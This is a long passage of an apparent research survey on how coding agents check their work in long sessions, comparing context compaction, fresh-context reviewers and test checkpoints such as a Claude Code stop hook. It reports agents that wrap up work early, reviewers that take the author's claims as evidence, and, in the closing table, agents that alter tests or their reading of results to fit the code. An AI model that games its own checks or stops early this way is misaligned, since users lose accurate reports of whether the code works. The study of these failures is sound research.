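Lindenbauer and colleagues ran SWE-bench Verified with the full history, with masking and with summaries. Each entry below gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task.

| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
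| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

Masking and summaries each cut the cost by about half in most cases, and summaries were no better despite being more complicated. For Gemini with thinking, both methods significantly lowered the solve rate, with a nine-point drop for summaries. This contradicts the paper's claim that neither method lowers it significantly.

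Summaries also made some runs longer. Gemini without thinking took 52 steps on average with summaries, 50 with the full history and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise have led the agent to give up. That would matter for checking, because if a summary includes "fixed the discount" but omits a failing test, the agent loses the evidence it should act on. But the researchers counted steps without recording what the agents did in them, so the extra steps could be tests, rereading or failed repairs.

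The right amount of masking depends on the harness. When the researchers moved from SWE-agent to OpenHands, a window of 10 steps made results much worse, and they had to widen it to 58 steps to match the results from summaries. They think this is because OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, which fill a short window with little useful information.

### Keeping what the current step depends on

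Wu and colleagues compared ContextWeaver with a sliding window that keeps the six most recent tool results in full, the same number ContextWeaver keeps. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could spend up to $3 per task.

| Benchmark | Sliding window | ContextWeaver |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Python | 66.5% | 72.6% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 43.2% | 46.7% |
| SWE-EVO | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| SWE-rebench, larger changes | 27.2% | 30.3% |
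| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 43.2% | 44.8% |

ContextWeaver also used 13% to 18% fewer steps. Some of that reduction comes from the spending limit. ContextWeaver's longer prompts make each step cost more, so runs that hit the limit end after fewer steps. In SWE-Bench Pro runs that both methods solved within the limit, ContextWeaver still needed 9% to 18% fewer steps, depending on the model.

Writing the summaries takes extra computation, which could have made the comparison unfair. In a test with another model, Kimi-K2.5, the researchers raised the sliding window's limit to compensate. The sliding window solved 53.4% of the Python tasks, and ContextWeaver solved 62.7%.

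Which old results an agent keeps seems to matter. On SWE-EVO, where agents implement all the changes in a software release, Wu and colleagues changed only what filled ContextWeaver's three places for older results. The success rate fell from 31.7% to 19.0% with the most recent steps and to 22.2% with random ones. A simple keyword search did as well as ContextWeaver, at 32.5%, so relevance helped on these tasks but the dependency links added nothing measurable. SWE-EVO has only 42 usable tasks.

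Selection by dependency can also hide what the agent needs. One task was to move a function from one file to another. In one run, the agent replaced an import that the rest of the file still used, which broke the code. The agent solved this task in two of three runs with the sliding window and in none with ContextWeaver. Wu and colleagues conclude that the latest full view of the file mattered more for this task than older dependencies.

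These results measure task success, and the harness did part of the checking. With both methods, except on Terminal-Bench, it ran the existing tests that refer to the changed functions and ended the run if the agent's own script passed and none of those tests newly failed. ContextWeaver also lists the latest test results at the top of the prompt, which makes an old failure easier to notice. But the full output of that failure is less likely to stay in the prompt, because the harness doesn't link new steps to steps with failed tests.

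On the Python tasks, ContextWeaver reduced exact repeats of earlier read commands from 2.3 to 1.2 per task with Sonnet and from 17.0 to 6.3 with Kimi. Rereading code counts as self-verification, so a simple count would show less checking, but in the recorded examples the sliding-window agents were mostly looking again for text that the harness had removed. One of these agents repeated earlier commands in 33 of its 110 steps and never edited a file.

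### Summaries and restarts across several bugs

A stronger test of compaction needs more than one request. *CHAINSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models 100 chains of related bugs, nearly all three bugs long, from Python projects. It compared three configurations. The baseline kept the full history. The second summarized older messages once the context passed 50,000 tokens, keeping the latest 50 messages. The third used subagents to read and edit files, so the main agent didn't take in their full contents.

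Agents first tried to fix each bug in code that already had the correct fixes for the earlier bugs. They then worked through each chain of bugs on top of their own fixes. In both cases, they started each bug in a fresh conversation.

| Configuration | Second bug, correct earlier code | Second bug, agent's own earlier code | Third bug, agent's own earlier code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 64.3% | 39.3% | 27.7% |
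| Summaries | 66.0% | 35.4% | 20.6% |
| Subagents | 58.1% | 29.9% | 17.5% |

Across all positions, replacing correct earlier code with the agent's own lowered success, in relative terms, by 33% with the full history, 40% with summaries and 41% with subagents. Jin and colleagues attribute the larger drops to lost information and inconsistency. That resembles Mittal's finding of a steeper decline with compressed histories, but the table suggests a narrower conclusion, because summaries did no harm when the earlier code was correct. Each bug also started a new conversation, so the summaries at the third bug couldn't have dropped anything the agent had learned at the first. The larger drop with summaries must have come from the code that earlier runs left behind, or from faulty code being harder to work with when part of the current run is missing.

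Jin and colleagues also let the conversation continue from bug to bug, which makes their study a direct test of restarts, although without a handover. In the baseline, which had no summaries or subagents, agents solved an average of 40.8% of bugs in fresh conversations and 39.5% in continued ones (averages calculated from the published results for each model). If the old conversation had made agents much more careless, and this had affected their fixes, restarting should have helped more. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 5.5 percentage points fewer bugs with the old conversation in the baseline, but GPT-5.5 did better with it in the other two configurations.

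About half of the baseline's failures at the second and third bugs were on bugs the agent had solved when it started from correct code. *FeatureArc* likewise found a much smaller gap between stages with and without compaction than between stages that followed a pass and stages that followed a failure. ChainSWE scores fixes with hidden tests and doesn't record how agents checked them, so its results wouldn't show whether an agent tested more carefully after a restart but solved no more bugs.

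### Remembering a fact and using it

Busch and colleagues came closest to testing the voucher decision. They planted facts in long coding sessions and asked about them up to 200 user requests later. Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and the researchers' own harness, running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, kept every fact but one. Sometimes the facts didn't have to survive compaction, because Claude Code at its default setting let the context grow to 277,000 tokens without compacting. In the hardest sessions, the agents followed standing rules, such as ending every reply with a certain line, in 74% to 99% of replies. In the other sessions, they nearly always followed them.

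This result is encouraging for recall with current models, but a direct question tells the agent what to look for. At step 200 of a session, the agent would have to remember the vouchers without being asked. Busch and colleagues also cite work by Wang and colleagues in which only about 17% of side constraints survived compaction, so the result may depend on the kind of information and on who writes the summary.

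In the same study, Opus 5.5 could decide for itself when to compact, and usually did so after finishing a task. It matched Claude Code's success at 34% lower cost than with a 200,000-token window. The benchmark scores task results, recall of facts and obedience to rules, but not the agents' own tests.

Information can also be lost before it enters the history. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux kernel activity. The largest prompt in 720 runs filled only 5.75% of the context window, yet the harness had cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length, discarding everything after that point.

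In a controlled experiment, the agent found the right answer in 15 of 15 runs with the cuts and 14 of 15 without them, but the cuts raised the median number of tool calls from 53 to 68. When the researchers also reversed the order of the fields, so that the cuts removed different ones, the median rose to 76. In these runs, the agent could find the culprit another way. On a recording from a real deployment, where the evidence was in only one place, the agent succeeded in none of 5 runs with the cuts and 3 of 6 without them.

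The study didn't use a coding agent or measure checking, but the same thing could happen with test output. Pytest lists the failed tests at the end of a long log, which is the part such a cut removes. An agent that reran the tests to find out what failed would appear to be checking more, but it would only be recovering a result the harness had discarded.

### Why some harnesses restarted instead

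A summary frees up room, but that doesn't help if the model still acts as though it is running out, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave very precise figures. Reminders at the beginning of the prompt weren't enough to stop it from finishing early, so Cognition put reminders at the end as well.

The same model often wrote notes for itself, especially near the end of its context window. When Cognition relied on these notes instead of its own summaries, performance fell because the notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details. A handover like this could easily omit the voucher decision. Cognition also found the model very willing to write and run small tests, and doesn't say that tests were among the things it cut short.

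Anthropic tried compaction with Sonnet 4.5 and found that it wasn't enough, because the same agent continued with a shortened history and could still wrap up its work early. A restart gave the next agent an empty context, so Anthropic made restarts a central part of its harness. The restarts required a handover with enough detail to continue the work, and they added complexity, tokens and delay to every run.

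With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the restarts and ran the whole build as one session with automatic compaction. Anthropic first wrote only that the new model had "largely removed" the habit of stopping early, and later called the restarts "dead weight". Neither Anthropic nor Cognition gives a rate of early stopping in these posts, so we can't tell how large the problem was or how completely it went away.

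No direct test of this habit in the newest Claude models seems to be public. The *LOCA-bench* results for other models were mixed. Busch and colleagues saw Opus 5.5 compact at around 50,000 to 80,000 tokens in a 1-million-token window, but they had told the models to compact at the end of a task. Opus then completed the rest of the session instead of stopping early.

### The missing measurement

Shortening the history has reduced costs, and the better methods keep success rates about the same or raise them. Nobody has shown that it restores rigorous checking. None of these studies compared the coverage or strength of an agent's tests before and after shortening, or checked whether its reports matched the results. The best evidence in favor is still that Gemma's recheck was longer and more useful after Rodionov and colleagues removed the plays, but the task was a mathematics problem and the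 plays weren't needed to solve it.

A researcher could measure this by saving a session at step 199 and continuing it many times from the same code, each time with the full history, a summary, masked output or a handover. The request would not mention vouchers. The researcher would then count how many agents test the €105 order and how many of those tests expect €95.

Until then, a user can make the decision depend less on the history by having the agent write a test. If the agent writes the voucher test at step 20, the expected €95 is saved in a file, which compaction, masking and restarts don't change. The test has to be right, though, because a wrong expected value would also be kept.

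## Review by a model that has not seen the session

When the shop's agent finishes the discount at request 8, its context contains three hours of its own decisions and claims of success, and it judges its code with all of that in view. A reviewer with a fresh context judges the same code without that history.

### What the reviewer receives and returns

For the discount, a review could go like this:

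1. The harness starts a new model call with an empty context. It passes on the request ("Take 10% off orders of €100 or more"), the diff, which lists the lines the agent added and removed, and a copy of the project in which the reviewer can run code.
2. It withholds the working conversation, including the author's plan, reasoning and claims that everything works.
3. The reviewer returns a list of findings, each with a location and evidence, such as "An order of exactly €100 costs €100, but the request implies €90."
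4. The harness adds the findings to the author's session. The author checks them, repairs what is wrong and runs its tests again.

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test a separate critic that works much like this. It can run its own checks but isn't allowed to change the author's work. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) recommends enforcing that limit through the reviewer's list of tools, because Claude Code can override a weaker setting meant to keep the reviewer read-only. The handbook's example reviewer can only read and search files, so it can't run the discount with an order of €100.

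A clean verdict also means little if the reviewer saw only part of the work. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) fed their review software simulated clean verdicts after delivering only part of the input. An earlier version counted the review as complete even when only 1% of the input had arrived, but the repaired version rejects a review if a single character is missing.

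### Fresh subagents and forks

According to Soldani, an ordinary Claude Code subagent starts with its own instructions, a message from the main agent, the project's configuration files and a snapshot of the repository's state, but not the conversation. A forked subagent inherits the whole conversation, so it can continue the main agent's reasoning separately but is a poor choice for checking it.

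Claude Code enables forks, which are copies of the current session, by default, and the main agent can start one on its own. A user who asks for "a review by a subagent" may therefore get a fork of the session that wrote the code. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* suggests asking for a subagent "that does not see our previous discussion". Soldani advises defining a reviewer and calling it by name with an @ sign, which ensures that this reviewer runs.

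Even an ordinary subagent may learn what the main agent thinks of its own work, because the main agent writes the message that starts the subagent. For example, "Confirm that the discount works" implies that the main agent thinks the discount works. The main agent can avoid passing on its conclusion by writing "Compare this diff with the request" instead.

### Why withholding the conversation might help

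First, a reviewer that reads a short diff and a request has far less text to search than the model that wrote the code, so context rot should affect it less.

The reviewer also hasn't committed to the author's reasoning. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a second pass by the author keeps the same selection of evidence and many of the same blind spots. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) supports this with experiments on ten models, which often rated the same output more favorably when the prompt presented it as their own earlier turn. The tests included judging whether code was correct and whether to approve a proposed change. The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and much weaker or absent for those of other models or people.

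These reasons lead to different predictions. If commitment is the problem, a fresh reviewer should already do better than the author on the first request. If length is the problem, the reviewer's advantage should be small at first and grow as the session goes on. Only the second result would support the complaint that checking gets worse in long sessions.

A reviewer that runs the same model as the coding agent has the same tendencies from training, even in a new context. If one of those tendencies led the agent to read "€100 or more" as "more than €100", the reviewer could make the same mistake.

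### Thirty files with 150 planted errors

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared review in a fresh session with review in the session that produced the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts. Song then had five errors planted in each, such as a business-day calculator that counts Saturdays as working days. The same model reviewed every file three times under each of four conditions.

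The score was F1, which combines two measures:

precision = findings that match a planted error / all findings

recall = planted errors found / all planted errors

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a file has five planted errors and a reviewer reports four problems, two of which are among the five. Precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%. A reviewer that reports twenty problems and finds four of the five errors has a recall of 80% but a precision of 20%, so its F1 is 32%.

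| Review | What the reviewer had | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The file only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Same session, once | The full history | 25.7% | 28.6% | Excluded | 27.1% |
| Subagent | The original prompt and the file | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The full history and the first review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

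The first version of the paper claimed that fresh review beat all three alternatives, based on tests of run 1 alone. Song later averaged the runs and withdrew most of that claim. Fresh review remains significantly better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), but not significantly better than a subagent that knows the prompt (p = 0.057) or a single same-session review (p = 0.26). Song excluded the third run of single same-session reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not be real model output. Including that run would make all three differences significant.

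Even the remaining result depends heavily on the first run. Fresh review scored 18.5 points higher than repeated review in run 1, 2.5 points higher in run 2, and 0.2 points lower in run 3. Without run 1, the average gap is about one point. The fresh reviewers also wrote in English, while the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean. The script that matched findings to errors compared the findings with Korean descriptions of the errors, so it may have missed some matches for the fresh reviewers.

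Reviewers found few of the errors in any condition. A fresh reviewer reported 4.5 findings per file on average, of which 1.4 matched errors. Fresh review did best on code, with an F1 of 40.7% against 37.0% for a single same-session review, but Song didn't test that difference.

The experiment also differs from an agent reviewing its own session because the errors were planted afterward. The model had never reasoned its way into them, and its history may even have contained the correct version. The fresh reviewer didn't have the request. It could notice that a calendar treats Saturday as a working day, but without the words "or more" from the request, it couldn't tell whether a discount should start at €100 or just above it. The subagent condition is closer to a normal code review, and it scored lower.

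### How long the author had been working

Song writes that production sessions routinely exceed 50,000 tokens and that a review takes about 5,000, but doesn't report how long the sessions in the experiment were. Each file was a short piece of code or text, so the sessions that produced them were probably much shorter than an afternoon of coding. The study can't show whether review by a model that has not seen the session becomes more useful as the session grows.

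No published experiment from 2026 appears to vary the length of the author's session and compare both kinds of review. The quantity of interest would be

effect of length = (fresh − same session, after long work) − (fresh − same session, after short work)

Suppose a fresh reviewer finds 50% of the faults after both short and long sessions, while the agent that did the work finds 40% after a short session and 25% after a long one. The advantage of fresh review grows from 10 percentage points to 25, so session length accounts for 15 of those points, and the other 10 were already present in short sessions.

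The nearest evidence comes from restarting the agent that wrote the code. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), agents rebuilt three programs and could run the originals to compare them with their own versions. Sessions that took over the existing code with an empty conversation made faster early progress in every comparison than the session that resumed with its earlier conversation. They also ended with a clearly higher score on one of the programs with the newer of two models. As its conversation grew, the resumed session kept making small edits to the same code with little improvement.

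This suggests that a long conversation can slow a coding agent down, but faster progress doesn't prove that the agents in fresh sessions checked their work more carefully. Those agents also wrote code, so their results don't show how well a separate reviewer would judge it.

### Critics with and without the author's history

Zhang and colleagues used a setup closer to practical code review. They tested seven coding models on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with a critic built on another model, Qwen3.7-Plus. All critics received the task and the coding model's changes, and some also received the trajectory. "Task-first" critics based their checks on the task alone, while "claim-guided" critics also used the coding model's assumptions and claims. For comparison, in eight designs the coding model itself had to recheck or continue its work when it tried to finish. The table gives the average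 change in the share of tasks solved, in percentage points.

| Who checks the finished work | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| The author, in its own session (eight designs) | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| Critic with the changes, task-first | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Critic with the changes, claim-guided | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Critic with the changes and trajectory, task-first | +9.5 | +3.9 |
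| Critic with the changes and trajectory, claim-guided | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Critics that had not seen the session usually did better than agents rechecking their own work. They raised the cost of a run by 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified, while rejecting an agent's first attempt to finish raised it by about 50% to 75%. The critics' advantage can't be attributed to the fresh context alone, because the critic was also a different model from all of the agents.

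Withholding the history had no consistent benefit. Critics that saw the trajectory helped more on Terminal-Bench, results on SWE-bench Verified were mixed, and critics that saw only the changes did better on a set of 18 visual tasks, such as building a playable game. A critic with the trajectory has more to read, but it reads the reasoning as another model's work, so the Terminal-Bench result fits the commitment explanation better than the length explanation. It is weak evidence for either, because the individual scores suggest that each model attempted fewer than 30 tasks per benchmark, three times each, and the gains varied a lot between models. On SWE-bench Verified, the task-first critic with the trajectory raised Kimi K2.7 Code's score by 16.1 points and lowered GLM-5.2's by 3.4.

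### Reviewers that read but don't run the code

In another experiment, Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. It passed 77% without any review, and the same percentage after criticizing its own code or after a review by a separate model call. With two independent reviewers, it passed 75%. These reviewers judged the code by reading it, whereas the critics in the previous experiment could run it, which may explain much of the difference between the two experiments' results.

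Review agents often don't run code even when they can. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) benchmarked review agents and found that they spent 75% of their turns reading and searching and only 8% running code. They opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs but identified the bug in only 56.2%. In some failures, they accepted the code author's claims, or the existing code, as evidence that the behavior was correct. Withholding the conversation from the reviewer doesn't prevent this, because comments in the code can contain the same claims.

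Qiu and Gill's own method adds a critic who reviews the review:

1. The reviewer examines the code and writes a list of problems.
2. The critic checks whether those problems are real and looks for others that the reviewer missed.
3. The reviewer answers, and the two continue for up to five rounds. Nobody changes the code during this exchange.
4. The author receives the agreed review and edits the code, and a new review begins. The process ends when both find no problems on the first pass.

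This raised the LiveCodeBench score to 87%. A larger system, with three independent reviewers and a fourth model to combine their opinions, reached 82%.

The method did worse when the task was to review code rather than write it. On 100 real code changes, a single reviewer had an F1 of 0.495 and the reviewer-critic pair 0.457, with another model comparing their findings to those of human reviewers. In one case the critic pointed out a real bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the critic dropped the objection. Qiu and Gill call this false consensus. They then required the critic to label each objection as either backed by specific code or only a concern, and required the reviewer to cite code when answering a concern. F1 rose to 0.533, but they had designed these rules after studying failures on the same 100 changes.

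On SWE-bench Verified, the method solved 75.2% of issues, compared with 71.6% without review, or 18 more out of 500. It used about 4.5 times as many tokens, which is a lot for such a small gain, particularly compared with the single critics that could run the code.

### Deliberate choices that look like bugs

A reviewer can also make correct code worse. In one of Qiu and Gill's cases, the task was to add one option to a table writer. The reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a separate reading function, and the critic didn't object that this was outside the request. The author then added a new function and removed an existing setting, and the patch failed the hidden tests. The agent without review solved the task with a smaller patch.

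*Jas* (Hickey, 2026) describes false alarms caused by missing context. Hickey spent seven weeks building five versions of a drawing program with Claude Code, whose subagents repeatedly reported the same nonexistent bug in the Swift version. In Swift's interface framework, `@StateObject` marks the part of the program that creates and owns an object, and `@ObservedObject` marks a part that receives it from elsewhere. A reviewing subagent saw `@ObservedObject` in one file and recommended `@StateObject`. But another file already owned the object and passed it down, so the code was correct and the change would have broken it. Hickey had Claude Code save a note telling later sessions to find the object's owner before acting on such a report.

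The reviewer made this mistake because it read too little of the project. It could have found the owner by opening the other file, without seeing the conversation. Hickey worked alone on one project and doesn't report how often the reviewer raised false alarms. He also saw the opposite problem in sessions longer than a few hours, when the agent forgot earlier decisions and reintroduced patterns he had rejected.

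Some decisions exist only in the conversation, such as the user's reply that vouchers are subtracted before checking whether an order qualifies for the discount. A reviewer that knows only "10% off orders of €100 or more" could reasonably report a bug when a €105 order with a €10 voucher gets no discount. If the agent that wrote the code no longer has the user's reply in its context, it may accept the finding and break correct code.

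One remedy is to write such decisions down where the reviewer will read them. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026), by the company GA technologies, describes a review system called Kleene whose reviewers start without the conversation. One of them reads the team's written rules and opens those that seem relevant to the change. Before reporting a problem, a reviewer must also answer yes to three questions: whether it could cause a fault in production or extra work later, whether it affects others who write the same pattern, and whether the evidence would persuade the developer. These questions should reduce false alarms, but the second could also suppress a real bug that occurs only once, such as a discount that starts one cent above the intended amount.

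Many reviews find nothing important. In Xu and Chen's trial, a model from another company reviewed 20 completed answers about a codebase and raised a significant problem in 8 of them (40%, 95% interval 19% to 64%). They can't yet predict which reviews a user could skip, and the trial didn't measure whether acting on the findings would have improved any code. For the shop, a compromise that takes little effort is to have a model that hasn't seen the session review the discount once, given the request and the voucher decision, and to have the author reproduce each reported bug before changing anything.

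## Tests run at checkpoints before the agent may continue

A checkpoint runs the shop's tests every time the agent tries to finish a request, whether or not the agent would have chosen to run them, whereas a reviewer examines the discount only when somebody asks. The checkpoint guarantees a minimum amount of checking, however long the session gets. But the tests may be weak, and the agent may respond badly when one fails.

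### What happens at a checkpoint

Suppose the user has set up a checkpoint at the end of every request. For the discount at request 8, it could work like this:

1. Before the agent starts, the user writes down three orders and their correct totals: €99.99 stays at €99.99, €100 becomes €90, and €105 with a €10 voucher becomes €95. These become three tests.
2. The agent writes the code, runs any tests of its own and tries to end its turn.
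3. The harness runs the three new tests, and the tests kept from requests 1 to 7, on the files exactly as the agent left them.
4. If they all pass, the turn ends. If the €100 order fails, the harness sends the agent the name of the failed test and the agent continues.
5. After a set number of failed repairs, the harness ends the turn and tells the user which tests still fail.

Tests from earlier requests catch mistakes that tests of the latest request can't. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, researchers at Amazon gave agents series of 20 requests and ran hidden tests after each one. Of the agents' first mistakes in a series, 38.5% broke only older behavior, while the new request worked. That code would have passed a checkpoint that tested only the latest request. When a first mistake broke older behavior, 85% of the time it was something that an earlier request in the same series had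 added or changed.

In one case, a command-line library gained three decorators in request 8. Decorators are short labels that change what a function does, and each of these could register a command by itself. Request 9 was for decorators that a programmer could combine. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at the project's history, concluded that there was "no earlier decorator contract to preserve" and rewrote the decorators so that two no longer worked alone. Its own checks passed, but they covered only the combined form.

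Someone also has to remove or update outdated tests. By the end of a series, later changes had overridden 24.5% of the earlier tests, and the researchers stopped requiring code to pass those. If the shop's user lowers the free shipping minimum from €50 to €40, the checkpoint will reject correct code until someone updates the shipping test.

### A stop hook in Claude Code

Claude Code users can build a checkpoint with a hook, a command that the harness runs at a set moment. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* explains that hooks run on the user's machine with the user's permissions. The command receives a description of the event as input and passes back its result through its printed output and exit code, the number a program returns when it ends.

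A stop hook runs when the agent tries to finish. In Anthropic's reference, its configuration has a command and an optional time limit. For another type of event, Anthropic shows that a hook can block an action by exiting with code 2 or returning a decision to block. According to claude.nagdy.me, an unofficial reference, exit code 2 from a stop hook sends Claude back to work.

If an agent can't fix a failure, the hook could send it back forever. The hook's input therefore includes a flag, `stop_hook_active`, which is true if a stop hook has already sent the agent back. Anthropic tells developers to check the flag or the session's transcript to prevent an endless run.

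Here is a sketch for the shop that allows three repairs, assuming there is no other stop hook:

```python
import json, pathlib, subprocess, sys

event = json.load(sys.stdin)
counter = pathlib.Path("/tmp") / f"repairs-{event['session_id']}"
repairs = int(counter.read_text()) if event["stop_hook_active"] else 0

tests = subprocess.run(["pytest", "-q", "checks/"],
                       capture_output=True, text=True)
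if tests.returncode != 0 and repairs < 3:
    counter.write_text(str(repairs + 1))
    print(json.dumps({"decision": "block",
                      "reason": tests.stdout[-2000:]}))
```

If a test fails, the agent receives the last 2,000 characters of the output, where pytest lists the failed tests. After the third failed repair, the script prints nothing and the agent can finish, so a complete version should warn the user.

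The limit on repairs is easy to get wrong. The third-party site claudefa.st says its example script keeps Claude from stopping until the tests pass, but the script exits without running any tests when the flag is set. The agent has to make one repair attempt and can then finish even if the tests still fail.

### What an unnoticed mistake does to the next request

The case for checking after every request, rather than only at the end, depends on how much harm an undetected mistake does in between. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* measures this more carefully than the other studies of successive requests. The researchers took 280 series of 20 changes each from the histories of 140 Python projects. A language model wrote each request from the tests the developers had added, and the agents never saw those tests. Depending on the model, agents completed 66% to 84% of the requests but left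 everything working at the end of only 39% to 67% of the series.

The researchers then gave agents the next request on different starting code. In one comparison, the starting code had passed all its hidden tests and was written by either the developers or the agent. Agents did about equally well on both. Across eleven models, the success rate on the agent's own code ranged from 3.6 percentage points lower to 0.8 higher than on the developers' code. The comparison excludes projects where the agent never produced enough verified code, which were 40 to 64 of the 140, depending on the model. It therefore shows that an agent's correct code is a good base in projects the agent can handle.

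In the other comparison, the agent had just failed a request and nobody told it. The table shows how often it then failed the next request's own tests, not counting failures carried over from earlier requests.

| Model | After a request that passed | After an unnoticed failure | Same requests as in the previous column, on the developers' correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.8% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
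| GPT-6 Astra | 4.3% | 28.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.6% | 25.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.9% | 30.4% | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 11.9% | 29.3% | not tested |

On average, the failure rate rose by 18 points, from 9% to 27%. Some of that rise occurs because requests that follow a failure tend to be harder. The last column accounts for this with results from the same model given the same requests on correct code. For Kimi K3, the faulty code explains the whole rise. For Fable 5 and Astra, harder requests explain about 9 points of it. The remaining 8.7 points for Fable 5 could be due to chance (95% interval −2.2 to 20.4).

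Three models also attempted the next request on the same faulty code in a fresh conversation. Starting fresh didn't help any of them, and Fable 5 failed slightly more often.

### What agents repair after a failed check

Next, the researchers told agents that their work had failed external verification and that they should fix the repository and submit again. According to the paper's summary, agents repaired a tenth to a third of their failed requests when the message gave no further detail, and a quarter to a half when it also named the failing tests.

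These ranges apply when the repair starts in a fresh conversation. Only two models have final results for the basic message. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 16.8% of its failures with the basic message and 44.5% with the test names. GPT-6.1 Sol repaired 12.6% with the basic message and 37.1% with the test names.

A session with a stop hook is closer to another version of the experiment, in which the agent made the repair in the conversation where it had made the mistake. Five models then repaired 29% to 45% of their failures after one basic message. For two of them, the researchers also tried repeating the message and naming the tests:

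| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic message, one attempt | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Basic message, up to three attempts | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| Basic message, up to eight attempts | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| Names of the failing tests, one attempt | 46.4% | 46.8% |

Agents given the names of the failing tests did about as well in one attempt as agents without them did in three. An agent can use a name like `test_order_of_exactly_100_euros` to find the fault, but if the message is only "verification failed", it has to search code it has already judged correct. More than 40% of the failures remained after eight attempts, so a limit of three or four attempts loses few fixes.

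When given test names, the same two models repaired only 28.2% and 32.5% of their failures in fresh conversations. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the experiment started from different failures, but it suggests that the old conversation can help with a repair, even if its length makes checking worse.

When agents successfully repaired a request, they failed the next one 3% to 12% of the time, compared with 23% to 31% when the repair was unsuccessful. The failures that agents could repair may have been milder to begin with, so the repair may not account for the whole difference.

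When the researchers sent the basic message after every failed request in a continuous conversation, the share of series in which every request passed rose by 8 to 16 points. With fresh conversations, the share of series that ended with everything working rose by 1 to 22 points, and the increase was statistically clear for seven of ten models. The repairs also raised the share of series in which an agent broke something that had worked by 3 to 9 points, though that increase was clear for only four models. The study didn't compare how agents tested their own work with and without the checkpoint, so we don't know whether a reliable outside check makes them more or less careful.

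### A three-stage feature with and without a checkpoint

To see what these repair rates could mean in a session, take a feature that the agent builds in three stages. In *FeatureArc*, agents passed 62.7% of first stages and about 70% of stages that followed a pass. Without a checkpoint, the chance of passing all three is

0.627 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.31

Now add a checkpoint that repairs a share f of the failures at each stage. A stage that would pass with probability p now passes with probability p + f(1 − p), so the chance of passing all three becomes

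(0.627 + 0.373f) × (0.70 + 0.30f)²

With f = 1/3, 627 of 1,000 features pass the first stage immediately, and the checkpoint repairs 124 of the 373 that fail, so 751 features continue on sound code. That number falls to 601 after the second stage and 481 after the third.

| Share of failures repaired | Features with all three stages correct |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| A tenth | 35% |
| A third | 48% |
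| A half | 59% |

This calculation combines pass rates from one benchmark with repair rates from another. The repair rates may not carry over, because the median reference solution in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* changes only 73 lines, about a sixth as many as in *FeatureArc*. The calculation also assumes that a repaired stage is as good a base for later stages as one that passed the first time.

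The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the checkpoint detects every mistake. If the user's tests catch only half of the failures, a repair rate of a third drops to a sixth, and the chance of a fully correct feature falls from 48% to 39%. A checkpoint that runs only the agent's own tests will catch even fewer. Those tests passed in 70% of *FeatureArc*'s incorrect stages, so at most a tenth of the failures could be repaired.

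### Who decides what the right answer is

An agent can make the same mistake in its tests as in its code. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, looked for this in 249 runs that ended with wrong code. The agents had to write finite element programs, which calculate how objects bend or vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. Three language models labeled what was wrong with the agent's checks in each run, and a fourth settled the 145 cases where they disagreed. A run can have several labels.

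| What was wrong with the checks | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 182 | 73.1% |
| They tested only general properties, such as symmetry | 175 | 70.3% |
| The code and the expected result shared an unvalidated assumption or error | 71 | 28.5% |
| The agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, to fit the code | 30 | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the code after its last test | 15 | 6.0% |
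| An assertion was too permissive to detect the error | 11 | 4.4% |

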